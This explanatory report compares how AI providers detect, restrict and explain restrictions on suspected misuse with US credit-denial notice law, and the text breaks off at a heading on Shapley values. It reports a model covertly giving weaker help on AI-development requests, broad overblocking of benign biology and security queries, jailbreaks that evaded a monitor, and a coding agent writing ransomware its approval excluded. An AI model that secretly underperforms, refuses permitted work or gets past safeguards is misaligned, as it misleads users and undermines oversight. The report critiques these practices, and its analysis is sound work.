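# Reasons and appeals for users whom AI providers restrict as misuse risks

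## What happens when an AI provider flags and restricts a user?

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, use automated systems to scan requests and accounts for signs of misuse, such as an attempt to write malware or get help with a biological weapon. These systems flag suspicious requests and accounts by marking them internally. A restriction is any step that then reduces the user's access, from blocking a single request to a permanent ban. Restrictions affect people who misuse the model, but also people whose ordinary work resembles misuse and who often learn little about why they were flagged. Whether providers should owe them specific reasons and a working appeal is an open question, but there is a precedent for requiring reasons. Since the 1970s, lenders in the United States have had to tell applicants why they were turned down.

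Helton (2026) describes a typical case from April 2026 in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. Helton practises red teaming, which means attacking an organisation's systems with its permission to find vulnerabilities. When Helton asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, it returned an error. Hooks are small scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically at set moments, for instance just before a programmer saves a change. Scripts that run automatically interest both attackers and defenders.

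According to the error message, Helton's question about git hooks appeared to violate Anthropic's Usage Policy and had "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content". The message didn't identify which part of the question had caused the block. Helton could fill in a form to request an adjustment under the company's Cyber Verification Program, or edit the last message, start a new session or switch to an older model. A few days after Helton registered, Anthropic approved the account for "Dual-use cybersecurity activities", with a warning that ransomware remained off limits, but Helton still had no explanation for the block.

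### From signal to restriction

A provider's detector is the set of classifiers, rules and thresholds that produces its flags. Providers describe their detectors in outline but keep the details private. OpenAI gave one of the fuller descriptions in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026.

The process starts with signals from content. OpenAI's monitor covers the user's prompts, the model's answers and its tool calls, which are the commands an agent issues to other software. Anthropic checks everything the model reads. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic's help page for users of its strongest public models, lists memory, connected services, web search results and files, and notes that text the user never typed can trigger a block. Based on that description, a programmer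 who opens a folder containing a sample of malicious code could lose access to the model halfway through an unrelated task.

Signals can also come from the account itself. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is working "a range of account trust signals" into its classifiers but does not list them. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access*, repeated failed logins or access from an unknown location may lead to a temporary downgrade. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* also lists reports from other users, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited material.

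Classifiers then check the text. In the GPT-5.3-Codex design, a fast classifier checks whether a text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts it into a category. OpenAI's categories are based on dual use, meaning knowledge that serves defence and attack equally well. Low-risk dual-use work is legitimate or educational but could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual-use work includes complex exploitation techniques, automated hunting for vulnerabilities and scanning at large scale. Harmful actions, such as producing working malware or stealing credentials, go beyond dual use. OpenAI built the monitor to catch high-risk dual-use content and harmful actions. It uses the results to block answers, send some traffic to weaker models and keep a running record on each account.

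Classifiers of this kind generally need someone to choose a threshold, the level of suspicion at which they flag content. OpenAI set its fast classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic is more open about the downside of such a choice. It explains that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, and calls this extra zone a "safety margin". For Claude Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

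OpenAI also applies thresholds to accounts, counting strikes against each one over time and referring some cases to expert reviewers. It does not disclose how many strikes meet a threshold, and it says that thresholds differ between products and will keep changing.

Human review comes late, if at all. A flagged Codex session goes through further automated analysis, and a human reviews only certain high-risk cases. An ordinary blocked request can hardly get human review, because the block takes effect while the user waits. Wrong flags also take up reviewers' limited time, which is a problem for the provider as much as for the user. OpenAI lists the limited precision of its monitors among the remaining risks of the GPT-5.3-Codex launch, because wrong flags lengthen the review queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

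### From one request to a whole organisation

Delay is the mildest restriction. In June 2026, OpenAI described extra safety checks that delay an answer while another automated system examines it. The content of a request usually triggers the check, but an account that has recently sent many risky-looking cybersecurity or biology requests may face it on every request, whatever the subject. Further activity of this kind extends that period. A stricter restriction is to block the request, so that the user gets no answer.

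A switch to a weaker model falls between the two. When a request to Claude Fable triggers a classifier, Anthropic's apps run it again on an older Opus model: Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and Opus 5 for biology and for work on building large language models. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the message that triggered the classifier is still in the conversation and can trigger it again.

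OpenAI can also restrict users without switching them to a different model. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that the model can be made to decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this but does not mention notifying these users.

Heavier restrictions apply to the account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a documentation page for developers who use its models through its programming interface (the API), an account whose traffic passes certain thresholds of suspicious activity may temporarily lose access to the models that OpenAI rates High or Critical for cyber capability. If the developer sends a safety identifier with each request, a code that stands for one end user, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without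 identifiers, it may cut off the entire organisation. For example, if a tutoring company serves 10,000 students through a single API account and sends no identifiers, one student's experiments with malware could cause all of them to lose access to the model.

Anthropic likewise ties its API warnings to thresholds across a customer's whole account, and it can put an organisation on hold for "unusual activity". Members whose own accounts are in good standing then see the hold when they log in, with a button to request a review. The last step is a ban, but users banned from Anthropic's consumer plans for violating the Usage Policy can still log in to delete their accounts or export their data, although the nature of the violation may limit what they can export.

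### Why false positives are unavoidable

A false positive is a legitimate user or request that the detector flags. Even a good detector will produce many of them because misuse is rare. Wrongly flagging a small share of the many honest users yields more flags than correctly flagging a high share of the few dishonest ones.

A hypothetical provider has one million accounts, 1,000 of them malicious. Its detector catches 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others.

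| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 999,000 | 4,995 | 994,005 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 5,895 | 994,105 |

Of 5,895 flags, 900 are right. That is about 15%. The general rule, with *b* for the share of accounts that are malicious, *r* for the share of those that the detector catches (its recall) and *f* for the share of legitimate accounts that it flags by mistake, is

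precision = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*f*)

where precision means the proportion of flags that are correct. Better recall barely moves the result: a detector that caught all 1,000 malicious accounts would still be right only about 17% of the time. The error rate among legitimate users does nearly all the work. To make even half the flags correct, the provider would have to push it down from 0.5% to about 0.09%, and raising the threshold to get there would normally let more malicious accounts through.

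Human review helps, but less than one might hope. Suppose reviewers clear 90% of the flagged legitimate accounts and uphold 95% of the flags on malicious ones. They would then restrict 855 malicious users and roughly 500 legitimate ones, so more than a third of the restricted users would still be legitimate.

The 0.5% rate is also only an average, and wrong flags are concentrated among people whose work looks like an attack. If 10,000 of the legitimate accounts belong to security professionals, and half of the false positives fall on them, the detector flags a quarter of those professionals and about one in 400 other legitimate users. Most users would then have no trouble with the system, while security professionals could find it close to unusable.

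No improvement in the classifier would eliminate all of these errors. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A maintainer preparing a patch and an intruder preparing a break-in might both type those words, and a system that reads only the text could not tell them apart.

Few figures on real detectors have been published. The reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex had a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on user prompts. On the model's answers, recall was 88.8% and precision was 24.1%, so roughly three in four flags on answers were wrong. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, filling it with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a system past its safeguards) that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor, and with cases on the border between high and low risk. Ordinary traffic contains far more easy cases,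 which should raise precision, but also a far smaller share of dangerous ones, which lowers it for the reason explained above. The published results don't show which effect is larger. OpenAI says it optimised for recall and accepted that the safeguards would sometimes block low-risk use.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 better illustrates how much of the error is a matter of choice. The company launched the model in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, reasoning that a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Two months later it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in tests the change cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Most of the people the first version turned away were therefore asking questions that Anthropic later decided the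 model could answer, including everyday ones about symptoms and lab results.

In cybersecurity, by contrast, Anthropic tightened its restrictions that summer. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

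### What users are told now

The information a restricted user receives depends on the product and the severity of the restriction. Anthropic's API gives the most systematic messages. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a safety classifier stops a response, the API returns a category and a one-sentence explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." The five categories are cyber harm, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and anything else the usage policy covers. Some refusals fit none of these categories, and both fields are then empty.

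This comes close to what lenders call a reason code, a short label chosen from a fixed list to identify a factor behind a decision. A developer's software can use the label to decide whether to try another model. The label would be of little help to someone in Helton's position, because it identifies the subject of the request but not the feature that led to the refusal. According to the same documentation, Anthropic charges for refusals that arrive before any output in the biology, AI-development and reasoning-extraction categories, where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. It does not charge for cybersecurity refusals at that stage, which suggests that the company knows it still gets more of them wrong.

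When Anthropic's apps send a request to a weaker model, they notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. OpenAI's apps tend to use more general wording. The messages OpenAI listed in June 2026 included "This content can't be shown" and an older one, "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". The company added that such a notice doesn't by itself mean it has found a violation.

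The current version of OpenAI's help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, keeps some practical advice from the earlier version. It advises security workers to aim for a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they do not need, and biologists to concentrate on prevention or analysis. This is a modest form of recourse, a step the affected person can take that would change the decision, although OpenAI warns that rewording a request does not guarantee success. The June version also explained that many recent risky-looking requests could put an entire account under extra checks, that these checks could follow a person between ChatGPT and Codex, and that they would lapse with time. A few weeks later OpenAI had removed all three points, leaving users under account-level checks with less information.

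Developers who lose access to OpenAI's stronger cyber models receive an error with the code `cyber_policy`, which identifies only the policy area. OpenAI refers to a seven-day period and invites anyone who thinks the limit is a mistake and needs access back sooner to contact support.

OpenAI promises less for its heaviest measures. Its policy on enforcement action says "we may notify you with details and reasons for our decision", which does not commit the company to doing either. Its help page on closed accounts lists the possible grounds in general terms, including breaches of the usage policies, security concerns, ignored warnings and failure to complete identity verification. OpenAI asks people who object to use the appeal link in the email they received, and provides a separate form for anyone who cannot access that email.

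Anthropic's list of grounds for a ban is even shorter: repeated violations of the Usage Policy, creating the account from an unsupported location, and violations of the terms of service. A banned user can log in and fill out an appeal form, but Anthropic warns that replies may be slower than usual.

Google's Gemini API worked similarly in 2025. It returned a block reason from a short fixed list that included safety and prohibited content. Google could also limit, suspend or close accounts after automated or manual review.

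Oddly, users get more specific explanations for smaller restrictions. When Anthropic declines a single request, the developer usually gets a category and a sentence of explanation, automatically and within seconds. A person who loses an entire account has a public list of possible grounds, and OpenAI may also send a notice with reasons.

### Restrictions that users discover for themselves

A silent restriction is one that the provider imposes without telling the user. Two episodes in 2026 brought such restrictions into the open.

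On 12 February, a week after the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan noticed that the Codex coding agent had slowed down in the afternoon and felt different. The subscriber turned on the program's logs and found a completed response recorded as coming from a December 2025 release of GPT-5.2, a weaker model than expected. The log extract was posted on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, under the title *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026).

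OpenAI had disclosed in the system card that it routes some high-risk traffic to less capable models, but Codex didn't display a message when this happened. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one member quoted the company's position at the time, which was that affected users could verify their identity to get the model back. OpenAI also planned to add notices throughout its Codex products that would tell users about the rerouting and link to the verification page.

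By one account, part of the problem was a bug, soon fixed, that had mistakenly flagged people for cyber abuse. Users couldn't tell a correct flag from a false positive or a software fault, and they could find out that the model had changed only by reading logs. A follow-up in the Hacker News thread reported the same rerouting on an account that had already passed the identity check.

OpenAI's list of messages that users may see now includes a notice that a request went to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse.

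Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card revealed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help, without users being able to see it, when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development. Because the model stayed the same, a suspicious user might have found nothing unusual even in their logs. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. Open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible.

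Anthropic's explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces, candidly gives its reasons for secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which allowed Anthropic to release it quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic concluded that keeping the safeguard invisible had been "the wrong tradeoff" and that users should be able to see which safeguards apply to them, and why.

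The argument has some merit. When the company reversed course, it warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so openness may well have led it to block some legitimate users it would otherwise have left alone. But a low number of false positives is little comfort when the people affected can't find out. Someone who sees a refusal can rephrase, complain or go to a competitor, whereas a researcher who receives a quietly weakened answer may conclude that a sound method doesn't work and abandon it. The provider also can't easily learn of its mistakes, because users don't appeal restrictions they don't know about.

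### Trusted access

Both companies offer similar trusted access schemes to people restricted by their cyber safeguards. These schemes relax the safeguards for users who prove their identity and a legitimate purpose. OpenAI introduced its version alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, acknowledging that restrictions meant to prevent harm had made good-faith work harder. Under the original rules, people who often used high-risk dual-use functions had to verify their identity to keep using them.

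An attacker and a defender can both send the request "find vulnerabilities in my code," so the provider needs information about the sender to tell them apart. The scheme supplies a verified name and employer. Malicious users should also be rarer among verified users, so a provider can loosen its thresholds for that group without allowing much more harm. Helton compares the approach to banks' customer checks, which begin with a confirmed identity and add scrutiny for higher-risk activity.

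The entry requirements have grown. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red, with separate approval needed for Red. Individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key. OpenAI rejects anyone whose verification shows they are under 18, and does not offer the programme in every region. Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers in October 2026 and aims to answer applications within seven business days, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. Applicants describe their security work and vouch for their security controls. Individuals can obtain only the lowest tier. Anthropic runs a parallel biology programme for life-science organisations.

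All of this establishes who the user is, but it doesn't explain the flag, as Helton's case shows. It also does little for a student, a hobbyist, or a person whose wrongly blocked request had nothing to do with security or biology. OpenAI warns approved users that they may still face blocks, delays and rerouted requests. Verifying a user's identity also doesn't guarantee good conduct. After joining Anthropic's programme, Helton found that Claude Code would write ransomware, which the approval email had excluded.

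Applicants who fail receive a second unexplained decision. OpenAI writes that when a person fails verification for Daybreak and remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the result or "provide details about the checks behind the result". Anthropic does publish the general factors it weighs, such as the nature of an organisation's work, its ability to confirm who the organisation is, and whether the organisation mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

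Users can lose access because of a provider's error and still have to reapply. OpenAI removed access from a number of individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and said the error was its own, but asked the affected users to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of approval.

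## What must a lender tell someone it turns down?

Two federal laws determine what a lender in the United States must tell an applicant it turns down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 bans discrimination in lending, and since 1976 it has also required lenders to give their reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970 regulates the companies that compile people's credit histories, and requires anyone who uses such a history against a consumer to disclose where it came from. A lender can put both disclosures in a single letter, called an adverse action notice.

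### Reasons under one law, sources under the other

The detailed rules under the ECOA are in Regulation B, which is now the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. Under the rule and official commentary in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. A refusal must normally be in writing and name the federal agency that oversees the lender. It must also either give the specific reasons or explain how to request them. Applicants have 60 days to ask, and the lender has another 30 to answer, so the reasons could arrive about four months after the application.

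Existing customers have the same right. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines adverse action to include closing an account or making its terms worse, unless the lender does the same to all or nearly all accounts of that class. The lender again has 30 days to send the notice. These cases are the closer parallel to AI services, where the heavier restrictions apply to people who already have accounts.

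The FCRA requires a lender to send a notice when a consumer report, the file that a credit bureau or similar agency keeps on a person, contributed to the rejection. The same rule applies to employers, landlords and insurers. The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* name the agency, give its contact details and explain that the agency played no part in the decision and can't supply the reasons. Consumers can get a free copy of the report if they ask within 60 days, and can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them.

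Those key factors don't count as reasons under the ECOA. If a lender turned someone down over unpaid debts, it must say so. It can't just list what lowered the score or mention that it consulted a report.

| | ECOA and Regulation B | FCRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who must send a notice | Lenders | Anyone who uses a consumer report against a consumer |
| Who receives it | Consumers and businesses | Consumers only |
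| What triggers it | Refusing credit, closing a credit account or worsening its terms | An unfavourable decision based at least partly on a consumer report |
| Main content | The principal reasons, or the right to request them | The agency's name, a free copy of the report and the right to dispute errors |
| Deadline | Usually 30 days | None |

The two disclosures are most useful together. Suppose a lender refuses someone a car loan because their credit file lists an unpaid card that belongs to a stranger with a similar name. Under the ECOA, the lender has to give a reason such as "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", which would puzzle an applicant who has always paid on time. The FCRA disclosure identifies the agency holding the file, so the applicant can order a copy, look for the delinquent debt and dispute the entry for the stranger's card.

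However, neither law gives the applicant a right to appeal the lender's decision. Once the agency corrects the file, the applicant can submit a new application or ask the lender to reconsider the old one, but these rules don't require the lender to reconsider.

### What counts as a reason

Regulation B requires a lender to give specific reasons for turning someone down, including the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, because almost anyone it turns down could be told the same thing. The error message Helton received from Anthropic has the same weakness, since saying that a question "appeared to violate" the Usage Policy is like telling an applicant that they fell short of a lender's internal standards.

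The reasons must also describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal factor because its connection to repaying a loan is unclear. If the age of the applicant's car was one of the main things that lowered the score, the lender has to list "age of automobile". If a single fact such as a past bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact. It also can't give an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough information to decide.

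Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the commentary covers these cases too. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls into a grey zone and an officer makes the final decision, the reasons must come from both. OpenAI's account enforcement has a similar structure, with automated strikes first and expert review in some cases. Under an equivalent rule, a user whom OpenAI banned after human review would learn what the reviewer found as well as the category the classifier assigned.

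Lenders can still keep a good deal private. The rule sets no fixed number of reasons, and the commentary advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. A lender has some freedom in how it identifies the main factors in a score. It must name each one but does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, it can list "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

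In that example, anyone can guess the direction. The direction is harder to guess from "type of occupation", a reason in one of the CFPB's sample letters. An applicant given that reason knows what the lender looked at, but not which jobs score well or how many points were lost. Under the credit rules, the lender must disclose the factor but may keep its weights and thresholds secret. A similar rule could suit AI providers, which worry about revealing how their detectors work. A provider could tell a user which feature of a request caused a flag without publishing the level of suspicion that triggers one.

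### Why Congress wanted reasons

The original ECOA covered discrimination based on sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, and added the duty to give reasons. The Senate committee's report on the amendments explains why, and *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, a Consumer Compliance Outlook article for bank compliance staff, quotes part of it.

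The committee's first aim was to deter discrimination. It reasoned that lenders would be effectively discouraged from discriminating "only if creditors know they must explain their decisions". If so, the rule can do some good even when applicants throw the letter away, because the lender has to think about its explanation before deciding. Federal appeals courts have taken up the argument. One called the notice provisions perhaps the most significant of the 1976 amendments in *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1983), and another cited their deterrent effect in *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004).

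The committee also expected reasons to educate people. An applicant who learned that the problem was a short time in the area, a recent change of job or too much existing debt could do something about it or wait. Finally, the committee expected reasons to expose mistakes, so that an applicant could correct wrong or inadequate information the lender had relied on.

These aims can conflict. Fintech Takes, a newsletter for the financial technology industry, gives the example of a lender that turns down a teacher because shrinking state budgets make the job less secure. To deter discrimination and correct errors, the lender has to give that reason, since it's the true one. But the teacher learns little of use from it, because few people would change careers to get a loan. Hearing about a less important factor, such as a high card balance, might be more useful. Regulation B favours accuracy, requiring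 the lender to disclose the principal reasons whether or not the applicant can act on them.

A user whom an AI provider has flagged by mistake most needs the chance to correct the error. A security researcher doing authorised work, for example, has no bad behaviour to change and needs to know what the provider got wrong.

### The checklist

Lenders complained about the 1976 rule because they didn't see how to reduce a complicated credit decision to a few reasons a consumer would understand. According to Fintech Takes, the Federal Reserve responded in 1985 with standard forms and a checklist of common reasons.

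The current version of the main form lists 23 reasons, including "length of employment", "no credit file" and "bankruptcy", plus a line marked "other". The CFPB accepts proper use of the form as compliance with the duty to give reasons, which makes it attractive to cautious lenders. From the start, the Federal Reserve warned lenders not to reprint the form and tick whichever factor came closest. According to Fintech Takes, most did so for the next 35 years. Lenders saw no return on writing better letters to people who weren't customers, and they thought departing from the official wording was legally risky. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversaw many of these lenders at the time, had other priorities.

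Ticking the closest box can mislead the applicant. The CFPB gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies. If it ticks "insufficient credit references", the applicant may collect more references from finance companies, which will not help. The lender should have written "insufficient bank references".

When lenders used a few dozen familiar factors, the form had a box for most of them. The form matched lenders' reasons less well as they began to use machine learning and data from outside the credit file, such as where people shop. None of its 23 reasons describes a person's shopping.

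### The circulars on algorithms

The CFPB addressed this in two circulars, policy statements to the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it said that a lender still has to give specific reasons even if its algorithm is too complex for anyone to identify them. A lender may not use a model that prevents it from giving accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own system is no defence. In a footnote, the agency added that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

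A year later, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) stated that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the nearest box on the checklist and that box doesn't describe the real reason. A reason can also be too vague to comply. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender believes the profession predicts income.

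In another example, close to the situation of a flagged AI user, a card company lowers a customer's limit because of what the customer buys. The CFPB thought "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and that the company would have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. Many AI notices are about as general, identifying only a subject such as cybersecurity.

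As a real example of this practice, the CFPB cited a fifteen-year-old complaint, which the FTC had brought against the credit card company CompuCredit in 2008. The FTC alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' active credit lines based on their behaviour, including purchases at pawn shops and night clubs. The complaint illustrates behavioural scoring, but it is only an allegation, and the CFPB did not cite it as a ruling on what a notice must contain. The age of the example fits Fintech Takes's description of notices as a neglected area of enforcement. The rules on reasons are strict on paper, but it is hard to know how often lenders have been penalised for giving vague ones.

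### What still binds lenders

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars together with dozens of other documents, including a 2022 advisory opinion on how the rules apply to existing accounts. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency gave the same reasons for withdrawing every document. It wanted to issue guidance only where that reduced the cost of compliance, it was cutting back enforcement, and it thought that nobody was entitled to rely on documents that were generally not binding. It did not argue that either circular had misread the law on reasons. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but both circulars appear on its *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

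The circulars mostly applied rules that appear elsewhere, so most of their requirements still apply after the withdrawal. The warning against checking the closest box on a sample form comes from the notes to the forms in Appendix C of Regulation B. The duty to describe the factors actually used and the "age of automobile" example come from the official commentary, and both remain in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. The duty to notify existing customers is in the regulation itself. None of these provisions makes an exception for complex models, so a lender that can't explain its model still has no lawful way to fill in the notice. Lenders did lose the circulars' detailed examples and their explicit statement that a model's opacity is no excuse.

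The CFPB announced in the same notice that it would limit its enforcement to what the statutes require. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still act, and applicants can still sue, so a lender that gives applicants a poor notice runs some risk, though probably less than in 2023.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The amending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), covers three subjects, none of which is the duty to give reasons. Most importantly, the CFPB now holds that the ECOA doesn't cover disparate impact, the idea that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it falls much harder on one group and has no good justification. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricts lending programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*,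 an article by the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the rule. In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups, represented by the Center, sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The amendment doesn't change the reasons a lender must give, but it makes them less useful for challenging discrimination. Suppose a lender's letters show that it often refuses people because of their occupation, and that the occupations it marks down are mostly held by women. Before July 2026, the regulation supported a challenge to that factor based on its effects. Under the new rule, an applicant would need evidence that the lender meant to treat women differently, which a letter with four short reasons is unlikely to provide.

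A separate rule, issued in May 2026, removed denial reasons from the data lenders must report on small-business loans, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Small businesses can still learn why a lender turned them down, but regulators will find it harder to see patterns across refusals.

### When a bank suspects fraud

Lenders usually deny credit because the applicant might not repay. Suspected fraud is a closer match for suspected misuse of an AI model, and lenders have a weaker duty to explain denials based on it.

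The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* explains that a credit card company doesn't take an adverse action when it refuses a single purchase because the pattern of use suggests fraud, so it doesn't have to give the customer a notice of reasons. If it closes the account on the same suspicion, Regulation B generally requires a notice. AI providers, by contrast, tend to explain a single declined request more specifically than a ban.

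Regulation B's rules on reasons don't cover current and savings accounts, because the regulation (*12 CFR 1002*) defines an account as an extension of credit, and a depositor isn't borrowing. Many US banks screen applicants for these accounts through specialist agencies such as ChexSystems, which collect information from banks about accounts that ended badly, for example because of unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud. A bank that rejects an applicant because of an agency's report doesn't have to give its reasons, but it must send the FCRA notice because the report is a consumer report.

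The applicant learns which agency holds the file, can get a free copy and can dispute what it contains. This gives innocent people some protection. If another bank recorded an identity thief's fraud under someone else's name, that person can find and challenge the entry, and a correction should help with every bank that consults the file. Disputes will probably work less well when the entry records only a bank's suspicion, because the applicant then has to show that the bank was wrong, possibly without knowing what made it suspicious.

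The FCRA notice also covers only consumer reports and certain other outside sources, not a bank's own records. If a bank's monitoring system flags a customer's transfers and the bank closes the current account on that basis alone, neither law requires it to explain. If it has reported the activity to the government, it must keep that report secret. An AI provider that bans a user based on its own logs is in much the same position. Even if the FCRA's rules applied to AI services, they would cover a ban based on a list shared between companies but not one based on the provider's own detector.

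## How does a lender turn a score into specific reasons?

A lender that turns someone down has to work back from a single credit score to the few factors that lowered it most. With a traditional scorecard, the lender can do this by hand in a minute, but the result depends on which other applicants it uses for comparison. The calculation is much harder with machine-learned models, and different tools for doing it often produce different reasons.

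### How a scorecard works

A scorecard gives an applicant points for each of several characteristics and adds them up. To build one, a lender sorts each characteristic in past borrowers' records into bands. Card utilisation, the share of a credit limit that a person is using, might have one band for under 20% and another for over 80%. The lender then compares how common each band was among borrowers who defaulted and among those who repaid. If 20% of the defaulters and only 5% of the others were in the over-80% band, that band was four times as common among defaulters, and its weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39.

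Characteristics overlap. For example, people with high card balances also tend to miss payments. The lender therefore uses logistic regression, a statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to give each characteristic a coefficient that accounts for the others. The lender then multiplies that coefficient by a band's weight of evidence to get the band's contribution to the score. Lenders usually rescale these contributions into whole points, with more points for lower risk.

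The weight of evidence is calculated from all past borrowers, so it ignores the rest of an applicant's file. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of 85% credit utilisation, which has the same value for someone with a clean fifteen-year record as for someone with a two-year record and recent missed payments. This is crude, but it makes scores easy to explain, because each factor contributes a fixed number of points and the total is their sum.

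### Points lost, compared with whom?

Suppose an applicant scores 115 on a four-factor scorecard with a pass mark of 180. The table compares the applicant's points with three possible yardsticks and gives each shortfall in brackets. All figures are invented.

| Factor | Applicant | Maximum | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 60 (40) | 35 (15) | 45 (25) |
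| Card utilisation | 25 | 75 (50) | 50 (25) | 48 (23) |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 40 (25) | 38 (23) | 33 (18) |
| Past delinquencies | 55 | 100 (45) | 60 (5) | 75 (20) |
| Total | 115 | 275 (160) | 183 (68) | 201 (86) |

The lender plans to give two reasons. The top two are utilisation and delinquencies if it compares the applicant's score on each factor with the maximum. If it compares them with the scores of people who just passed, inquiries (recent applications for credit) replace delinquencies. Real scorecards have more factors, so even a notice with four reasons leaves some out.

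The lender could truthfully give either past delinquencies or credit inquiries as the main reason for rejecting this applicant. The applicant lost 45 points for delinquencies and only 25 for inquiries. But people who narrowly got the loan had lost 40 points for delinquencies and almost none for inquiries, so inquiries explain more of why this applicant was rejected and they weren't.

The advice is different, though. A default generally stays on a US credit file for seven years, so an applicant told about delinquencies can do little but wait. Inquiries stop counting much sooner. If this applicant paid off the cards and stopped applying for credit long enough to earn full points on both factors, the score would rise to 190, which is enough. Paying off the cards alone would bring it only to 165. An applicant who didn't know inquiries mattered might also apply to several other lenders that week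 and lower the score further.

The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation B "does not require that any one method be used", but it describes two that are acceptable. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant "fell furthest below the average score" of people "whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score", or it can use the average for all applicants instead. Any other method is acceptable if it "produces results substantially similar to either of these methods". The commentary doesn't mention comparing applicants with the maximum score.

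The two approved methods can produce different lists of reasons. In the example, comparing the applicant with all applicants makes credit history the top reason, followed by utilisation, because the typical applicant has a longer record than those who barely passed. The commentary has no rule for choosing between the lists. Whether subtracting from the maximum is acceptable seems to depend on the scorecard, since here it produces a pair of reasons that matches neither approved method.

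According to the CFPB's archived post *Innovation spotlight*, the two example methods date from 1982, and it is uncertain how they apply to current AI models.

### Shapley values

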